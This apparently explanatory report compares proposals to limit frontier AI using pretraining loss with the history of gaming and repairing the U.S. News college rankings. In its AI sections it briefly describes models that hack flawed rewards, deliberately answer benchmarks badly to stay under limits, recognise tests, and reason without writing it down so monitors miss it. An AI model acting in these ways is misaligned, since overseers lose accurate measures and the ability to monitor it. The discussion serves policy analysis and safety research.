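Limits on computing power have become less useful too. In December, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic had called this number a starting point for regulation when it supported California's SB 53. Better algorithms had made the number a poor guide to a model's ability, even if no developer tried to stay below it.

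On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. After pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, developers can measure its log-perplexity, also called loss, which shows how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If p is always one half, the loss is 0.69 in natural logarithms and the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

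The table gives the levels Pachocki associates with particular abilities, measured on OpenAI's own code. The middle column assumes natural logarithms.

| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

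Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki sees this as a reason to track loss, since safety tests can cover only dangers that someone has thought of. Benchmarks also become less useful over time, while researchers have used loss for years. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, backed the idea. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that they too would combine perplexity with other evaluations.

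Pachocki admits four weaknesses in loss as a measure. Companies use different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond to any task people care about, and it does not capture progress made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, so small reductions near that minimum may bring large jumps in ability.

Pachocki defends loss as a measure by noting that many teams have worked hard to reduce it and that models have kept getting more intelligent as it fell. This is little evidence of how well loss would work as a limit, because those teams wanted capable models and reducing loss was a good way to build them. Under a limit, a developer would want a capable model with a high measured loss, and few people have had a reason to look for ways to build one.

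### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but had three objections to using loss as a limit.

Loss does not measure what models learn from reinforcement learning, the stage that follows pretraining. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

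| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss sets a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound.

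These figures depend on Anthropic's index. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, the index relies mostly on Anthropic's internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public scores. But the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large, and Pachocki agrees that reasoning makes models much more capable without reducing loss.

Kaplan's second objection, for which he cites Goodhart's law, is that developers could game the measure. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on the reply, mentions changes to the training set-up and the evaluation format as ways to do this. It could be as easy as changing how the text is split into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 200. If the software splits the passage into 250 tokens, the loss per token is 0.80. If it splits the passage into 200 longer tokens, the loss per token is 1.00, slightly worse than GPT-3.5's,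 although the model predicts the passage just as well.

Measuring loss per character would prevent that trick but not others. Pachocki notes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code worse than their general ability would suggest, because of their training data. A developer could therefore stay above the limit by leaving code out of pretraining and teaching it later. It could also stop pretraining just above the limit and continue much the same training under another name, since Pachocki says the boundary between training stages can blur.

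The third objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which can teach reward hacking if the rewards are flawed.

Kaplan would instead combine a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. These are also proxies, and a developer near a limit on the index would want low benchmark scores, which a model can easily produce by deliberately answering badly. Using several measures helps only if a developer cannot easily game all of them at once.

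### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. OpenAI never proposed relying on loss alone, and Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool. They mainly dispute how much a limit should depend on loss.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its public index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. This was roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning spread. Loss therefore did not reflect most of the progress of those years, which supports Kaplan.

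The evidence from 2026 is more favourable to OpenAI. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, instead of nearly three years. The breakthroughs in mathematics came while loss was falling at the faster rate. Anthropic's unreleased November model also had a sharp drop in loss and a clear jump in ability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But developers may have improved reinforcement learning in the same models, so these cases cannot show how much of the gain came from pretraining.

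An experiment could separate the effects of pretraining loss and reinforcement learning. A developer could take several pretrained models with different losses, give each of them several different amounts of reinforcement learning, and measure the ability of every resulting model. If ability depended mostly on loss, a limit on loss would work much as OpenAI hopes. The limit could also work if reinforcement learning added a predictable amount. For example, if the gain never exceeded the 22 points that separate o3 from GPT-4o, developers could set a stricter limit to allow for it. If the gain had no clear ceiling, a limit on loss would not restrain capability.

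Outsiders could test the claim about gaming before anyone adopts a limit by asking a skilled team to raise a model's measured loss as far as possible without making the finished model less capable. If the team managed this cheaply, developers could too.

It is harder to tell whether a shift to reinforcement learning would make AI more dangerous. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Anthropic's automated misalignment score falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, its smallest recent model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This fits Kaplan's view that larger pretrained models are safer, but he warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The increase in gaming that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found after reinforcement learning also supports him. However, gaming need not increase in every model. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*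 describes a new test on which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8 per cent of cases.

Kaplan concedes that models with more pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Researchers would therefore have to compare equally capable models, some with more pretraining and others with more reinforcement learning, and measure both how often they cheat and how often monitors catch them. Researchers cannot observe how developers respond to a limit until one exists, but they could record now how much computing power each company uses for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, so that they can detect a later shift.

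## Changing, auditing and abandoning a measure

OpenAI and Anthropic can argue about a limit on loss before any developer has tried to get around it, but U.S. News has had to repair its formula while colleges were gaming it. Since 2003 it has dropped most of the measures that colleges could easily raise. Some of these changes created new ways to game the ranking, and others stopped rewarding colleges for things that students want.

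### Repairs from 2003 to the 2024 edition

In 2003 U.S. News dropped yield, the share of accepted students who enrol. An editor, Sara Sklaroff, called it "a figure that schools have tried to manipulate" to the detriment of students, according to the Southeast Missourian's *US News to drop rating in annual college rankings*. Yield had counted for only 1.5 per cent of the score, but Steinberg reports in *College Rating by U.S. News Will Now Skip a Key Factor* that colleges thought it important enough to admit more students through binding early decision.

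Dropping yield removed only part of colleges' incentive to use early decision, which also lowers their acceptance rates. The formula still counted acceptance rates in 2017, when Politico found that it encouraged colleges to favour wealthier applicants. *U.S. News & World Report's 2019 College Rankings Prioritize Economic Diversity* (Dobush, 2018) reports that U.S. News revised the formula for the 2019 edition, but that the results barely changed.

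The 2024 edition brought a much larger revision. By Wake Forest University's count, 17 of its 19 factors were new or had a different weight, and five old factors had been removed. The table lists the main changes since 2003, including one from the 2027 edition. The last column lists incentives that follow from the formula, whether or not any college has acted on them.

| Change | Tactic it discouraged | Incentive it left or created |
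|---|---|---|
| Yield dropped (2003) | Early decision, to raise yield | Early decision still lowered the acceptance rate |
| Class size dropped (2024 edition) | Capping classes at 19 | Less reward for teaching in small groups |
| Faculty degrees dropped (2024 edition) | Overstating teachers' qualifications | No points for hiring better-qualified teachers |
| Alumni giving dropped (2024 edition) | Collecting $5 gifts | None obvious |
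| High school standing dropped (2024 edition) | Admitting weaker students in January or as transfers | Transfers could still stay out of the graduation rate |
| Share of graduates with federal loans dropped (2024 edition) | Preferring students who need no loans | Persuading more students to take small loans |
| Median debt replaced by earnings (2027 edition) | Persuading more students to take small loans | Renaming programmes, or steering low earners into further study |

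The incentive to encourage small loans arose because U.S. News removed only one of its two debt measures. It still gave 5 per cent of the score to the typical debt of graduates who had borrowed. Suppose five graduates owe $8,000, $12,000, $16,000, $20,000 and $24,000, so the median is $16,000. If two classmates who needed no loan each borrow $2,000, the median falls to $12,000, although the class owes more in total. Before the 2024 edition, the college would have lost points for having more borrowers.

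Vanderbilt University fell from 13th to 18th in that edition. Its chancellor complained that U.S. News had discarded standard measures of quality such as class size and teachers' qualifications, Inside Higher Ed reported. Vanderbilt had an interest in keeping those measures because it had done well on them, but the complaint about class size has some merit. Although the old measure rewarded a class of 19 over a class of 20, it also rewarded colleges that really taught in small groups. The alumni giving measure is less of a loss, since $5 gifts could easily raise it.

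BestColleges' *U.S. News Adjusts Rankings Methodology, Emphasizes Diversity* reports that U.S. News still prints class size, faculty degrees, alumni giving and high school standing on each college's profile page. This is a sensible compromise, because a student who cares about class size can look it up, and a college can't raise its rank by changing it.

The revision also moved most of the data to outside sources, but colleges could still choose whether to be scored on their own faculty figures or federal ones. The federal figures were a year older and covered more people, including part-time staff in university hospitals. Kelchen, who works on a rival ranking, would bet that data offices across the country were calculating which option gave them the better score. If two versions of a figure have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the better one is too high by 0.56 on average.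 U.S. News could avoid this bias by using the federal figures for everyone.

### Graduates' earnings

In September 2026 U.S. News replaced the remaining debt measure with graduates' earnings by major, also worth 5 per cent. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology scored 100 and Princeton 99, which ended Princeton's 15 years in first place. MIT ranked first on the new measure and Princeton eighth, according to HK01's *2027最新美國大學排名大洗牌 麻省理工學院MIT登綜合大學第一名*. Princeton had also been strong on the debt measure, as its borrowers typically left owing $10,320, compared with $14,768 at MIT. The swap therefore helped MIT in two ways, without either university having to teach better or worse than the year before.

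U.S. News gave reasonable grounds for replacing debt with earnings. Federal rules limit how much undergraduates can borrow, so colleges differed less on debt than people assumed, and the data were old. Earnings are also closer to what many families want from a degree. But earnings depend on the subject studied, and a simple average would reward colleges for teaching engineering instead of history. In an invented example, two colleges teach only those two subjects.

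| | College A | College B |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 80% of graduates, earning $90,000 | 20% of graduates, earning $100,000 |
| Historians | 20% of graduates, earning $50,000 | 80% of graduates, earning $55,000 |
| Average earnings | $82,000 | $64,000 |

College B's graduates earn more in both subjects, but College A's average is $18,000 higher. Comparing graduates within majors puts B ahead and prevents either college from gaining points merely by closing its history department.

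Adjusting for colleges' mix of majors can change their ranks considerably. The California Maritime Academy fell from seventh to 19th for earnings when Georgetown CEW's *Ranking Your College* made this adjustment. The Colorado School of Mines fell from 26th to 76th among national universities when a commercial ranking made a similar change, according to Degreechoices' *How we changed our rankings*. Its mechanical engineers earned about as much as mechanical engineers elsewhere. Technical universities still gained from the U.S. News measure. Caltech rose from 11th to joint fifth, and Stevens Institute of Technology from 80th to 59th. Their graduates may have learned more, been more able students to begin with, or moved to places where pay is high.

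The earnings figures come from the College Scorecard, a federal database, so a college cannot send in a better number as the Temple dean did. It can still influence which graduates are counted. The measure covers graduates who received federal aid, have no higher degree and are four years past graduation. The Scorecard also leaves out people who are not working or are enrolled elsewhere, according to Financial Express' *New data reveals America’s highest-paying colleges for graduates*.

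Suppose five graduates in a major would earn $40,000, $50,000, $60,000, $70,000 and $80,000. If the college persuades the two lowest earners to take a master's degree, and only the other three are counted, the median rises from $60,000 to $70,000. Further study may be right for those two, but the college can no longer advise them impartially because it benefits if they enroll.

A college could also make its results look better by renaming a programme. Suppose that computer science graduates earn an average of $100,000 nationally and information science graduates earn $75,000. A college whose computing graduates earn $90,000 is 10 per cent below the first average and 20 per cent above the second, so it would benefit from calling the programme information science if it could plausibly do so.

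The delay protects the measure to some extent. A college that changes its admissions now will not see the effect on earnings for about eight years, which is longer than many presidents stay. But the delay also weakens the reward for better teaching. Colleges have a reason besides the ranking to care about earnings, because the Education Department has introduced an earnings test for individual programmes. Blake (2026) reports in *Updated ED Data Shows Earnings Test Could Impact More Students* that more students than the department first expected are in programmes likely to fail.

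### The publisher's own incentive

A magazine may have commercial reasons to change a ranking formula even when nothing is wrong with it. The college issue was one of U.S. News's best sellers and supported other profitable guides, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Magazine to drop rating in annual college rankings*. If the rankings hardly changed, last year's issue would serve readers almost as well as the new one.

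Economic theory gives a less obvious reason for changing a formula. If a ranking only reports quality, its publisher does best with weights that match what students care about. But if the ranking also creates prestige that students value, the publisher does better with weights that differ from students' preferences, and better still by changing the weights over time, even when those preferences stay the same. A formula chosen to benefit readers and the publisher together would gradually stabilize.

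This is a model of the publisher's motives, and the history of the ranking fits it only loosely. The publisher made most of the large changes in response to specific criticisms, and ConsumerAffairs' *US News releases 2026 college rankings with few changes* reports that the 2026 edition kept every factor and weight the same. A publisher might well have made the same changes in 2024 whether it wanted to attract attention or to stop gaming.

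Whatever the motive, frequent changes make the ranking harder to interpret. The University of Denver fell to a ten-way tie for 124th place in a year when its overall score rose. The university's *In Response to U.S. News University Rankings* attributes the drop to the new formula. The Miami Hurricane reports that about a fifth of the colleges moved to a different category in the 2027 edition, and that U.S. News warned readers not to compare those colleges' new ranks with their old ones.

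### Colleges that stopped taking part

Yale's law school stopped sending data to U.S. News in November 2022. Axios' *Vanderbilt doubles down on criticism of U.S. News rankings* (2023) notes that several other prominent law schools, including Vanderbilt's, did the same. Harvard's medical school withdrew in January 2023. U.S. News kept ranking law schools using public data and gave more weight to bar exam results and employment. In 2024 it sorted medical schools into four tiers instead of numbering them.

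About one in five undergraduate colleges sent no data for the 2024 edition, but few had refused as a matter of policy. U.S. News still ranks these colleges, using federal and other outside data. A college that withdraws saves some work and avoids the temptation to misreport, but applicants still see its rank, as they do Columbia's.

Refusing to rate other colleges would damage the ranking more than withholding statistics. The peer survey makes up 20 per cent of the score, and no government database could replace it. Kelchen was surprised that protests had not concentrated on it. The survey's response rate had already fallen from 68 per cent in 1989 to 30.8 per cent in 2023. That year, U.S. News began to discard the ratings submitted by any college that withheld its statistics, so a protesting college could no longer influence its rivals' scores.

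### Audits and random checks

An audit deters false reporting if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. Suppose a false class-size figure is worth $1 million to a college. If U.S. News checked one college in 20 and always caught the lie, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million. If it checked one in four, the penalty would have to exceed only $4 million. The magazine should choose the colleges at random, since an audit won't deter a college that knows it won't be checked that year.

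Audits can find false data. Thaddeus checked Columbia's class sizes against a public directory, and the Chicago retests found classes whose official gains were largely false. But somebody has to pay for audits, and a magazine that earns money from a ranking may not want to reveal how many errors the ranking contains.

An audit would also have passed most of what Clemson did, because its classes really had 19 students and its graduates really gave $5. Outside data have the same limit, and they are only as good as the rules for compiling them. Columbia had given the government its figure of $3.1 billion for instruction, much of which was apparently the cost of treating patients.

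### Several measures at once

A college gains less from gaming a score if the score combines several measures and each needs its own trick. In the earlier model of a college that can either improve or game, half of any rise was real when there was one measure and gaming was as hard as improving. If the score is instead the average of four measures, better teaching still raises it as much as before, because it raises all four. A trick that raises one measure by a point adds a quarter of a point to the score, so the college does a quarter as much of it, and its effect on the score is a sixteenth of what it was. Four such tricks together have a quarter of the original effect.

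| Measures in the score | Share of the rise that is real |
|---|---|
| One | 50% |
| Four, equally hard to game | 80% |
| Four, one of them ten times cheaper to game | 55% |
| The same four without the cheap one | 75% |

One measure that is easy to game undoes most of the benefit of using many, which is a good reason to drop something like alumni giving even from a long list. The calculation also assumes that no single tactic raises every measure. Admitting richer students might raise graduation rates, test scores and earnings together, and adding measures would not help much against that.

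Having many measures also makes it easier to hide a bad result. New College of Florida has fallen from 76th to 150th among liberal arts colleges since 2023. *How Colleges Spin Rankings Outcomes* (Moody, 2026) reports that the college's press release this year left out its overall rank and praised its gains in spending per student, the academic profile of new students and full-time faculty. The 2027 formula has up to 17 measures. If each independently had an even chance of improving, a college would have at least three gains to publicise 99.9 per cent of the time.

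### Secret and changing formulas

Colleges can't target a measure they don't know about, but U.S. News keeps only part of its formula secret. It publishes its weights but not everything that goes into each category, according to Spivey Consulting Group's *Understanding the U.S. News & World Report Rankings* (2020). Lee Kats, the Pepperdine dean, told the Pepperdine Graphic that colleges get no advance notice of changes and called the ranking "a black box", but U.S. News announced several changes to the 2024 edition about four months before publication, BestColleges reported. Outsiders can work out much of the formula, as Gnolek and colleagues did, and colleges don't need the exact formula to see that a higher giving rate will help. Secrecy also prevents applicants from judging whether the ranking measures anything they care about.

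Frequent changes to the formula discourage slow improvements more than quick tricks. Suppose U.S. News has a 20 per cent chance of dropping any given measure each year. A trick that raises a college's score next year has an 80 per cent chance of still counting by then, while better teaching that raises the graduation rate six years from now has only a 26 per cent chance. A president who expects the formula to change will therefore favour tricks such as asking alumni for small gifts, which quickly raise the share who donate.

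Random choice among known measures is more promising. Frankel and Kartik cite work by Ederer, Holden and Meyer on how random rewards can reduce gaming and improve effort. A school could announce that teachers' bonuses will depend on students' scores in either basic skills or writing, then draw lots after the tests to decide which. Teachers then have a reason to teach both. But the school must be able to measure both, and teachers may resent losing a bonus by chance.

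### Lower stakes and broader bands

Lowering the stakes attached to a measure reduces gaming, but it also reduces any real effort the target was producing. When colleges differ in their ability to game a score, lower stakes make the score a better guide to quality, so they suit measures meant to inform people. They are less suitable when the purpose is to change behaviour, as with the English targets for hospital waiting times.

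U.S. News does not control how much its readers care about rank, but others can lower the stakes a little. Governing boards, for instance, can stop promising presidents a bonus for a better rank.

Grouping colleges into broad bands lowers the stakes for most of them. Suppose U.S. News put 200 universities into four bands of 50, and no university could move more than four places by its own efforts. Only the 24 universities within four places of a boundary could then change bands. Spending grew less at colleges that U.S. News placed in broad tiers than at those it ranked individually, though the comparison has weaknesses.

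For those 24, however, moving one place could matter more than before. Hobart and William Smith fired an administrator after dropping from the second quartile to the third, and universities in the bottom tier later fell behind in research money and out-of-state tuition. As with a pass mark, people are tempted to concentrate on whatever is just below the boundary. U.S. News could avoid boundaries by giving each college its own range, such as "40th to 48th", based on how much ranks vary by chance.

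### Giving a gameable measure less weight

Frankel and Kartik found another remedy, which requires no new data. A decision-maker can commit to relying on the measure less than the evidence seems to justify.

Suppose a college uses a test score to estimate applicants' quality, and multiplies the score by a weight r. A higher r makes applicants game the score harder. If gaming ability is unrelated to quality, the average squared error of the estimate is

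(1 − r)² + k²r⁴,

where quality has a variance of 1 and k again compares the spread of gaming ability with that of quality. The first term is the error from ignoring real differences between applicants. The second comes from gaming, and it grows quickly because a higher weight both provokes more gaming and gives more credit for it.

| How the college chooses the weight | Weight, k = 1 | Error, k = 1 | Weight, k = 3 | Error, k = 3 |
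|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses data from before anyone gamed it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Uses the weight that fits the data it produces | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Commits to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight to put on a measure is always lower than the weight that fits the data it produces. A small cut from that stable weight makes the estimates only very slightly worse for a given set of scores, but it also reduces gaming, which makes the scores clearly more informative.

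The extra gain from commitment is modest in these two examples, at 9 and 7 per cent. Most of the benefit comes from allowing for gaming at all. But commitment has a second advantage when k is 3. A college that re-estimates the weight every year keeps swinging between a high weight and a low one instead of settling at 0.40. Its errors are about 5.2 one year and 0.76 the next, so a constant weight of a third does far better.

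Such a promise is hard to keep. With k = 1 and a weight of 0.59, applicants game the score less, so the weight that best fits the new data is 0.74. A dean who raises the weight to match will bring the gaming back. Competition makes restraint even harder, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores will lose good customers to banks that don't. Frankel and Kartik suggest that the government might have to intervene in such markets.

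Their calculation counts only accuracy. The money and time that applicants waste on gaming would justify a still lower weight. If the score also encouraged real learning, that would justify a higher one. (The KL penalty in AI training is a relative of this idea, since it also limits how far anyone acts on a faulty score.)

### When to keep a flawed measure

Without a ranking, applicants would still have to choose a college, and many would rely on reputation. Judging by the peer survey, reputation is not very reliable. Fewer than a third of the administrators who receive the survey now reply, and one university president gave the bottom mark to half the universities on his list. Reputations also change slowly, so they favour colleges that were good a generation ago.

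A measure that colleges have partly spoiled can still make a ranking more accurate. Suppose that reputation has a correlation of 0.5 with good teaching, and that an uneven pay race has reduced the correlation for faculty pay to 0.35. If their errors are unrelated, the best combination of the two has a correlation of 0.57 with good teaching. The gain would be smaller in practice, because wealth probably inflates both measures. Dropping pay might still be right if colleges were wasting enough money on raises, but the fact that pay has become less accurate would not be enough to justify it.

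The case for keeping a measure is weakest when people harm the goal to improve their scores, as surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania apparently did by turning away frail patients. Even then, the states could have kept using death rates by publishing them for everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not the patient had surgery. A hospital would then have gained nothing by refusing to operate on someone who needed it.
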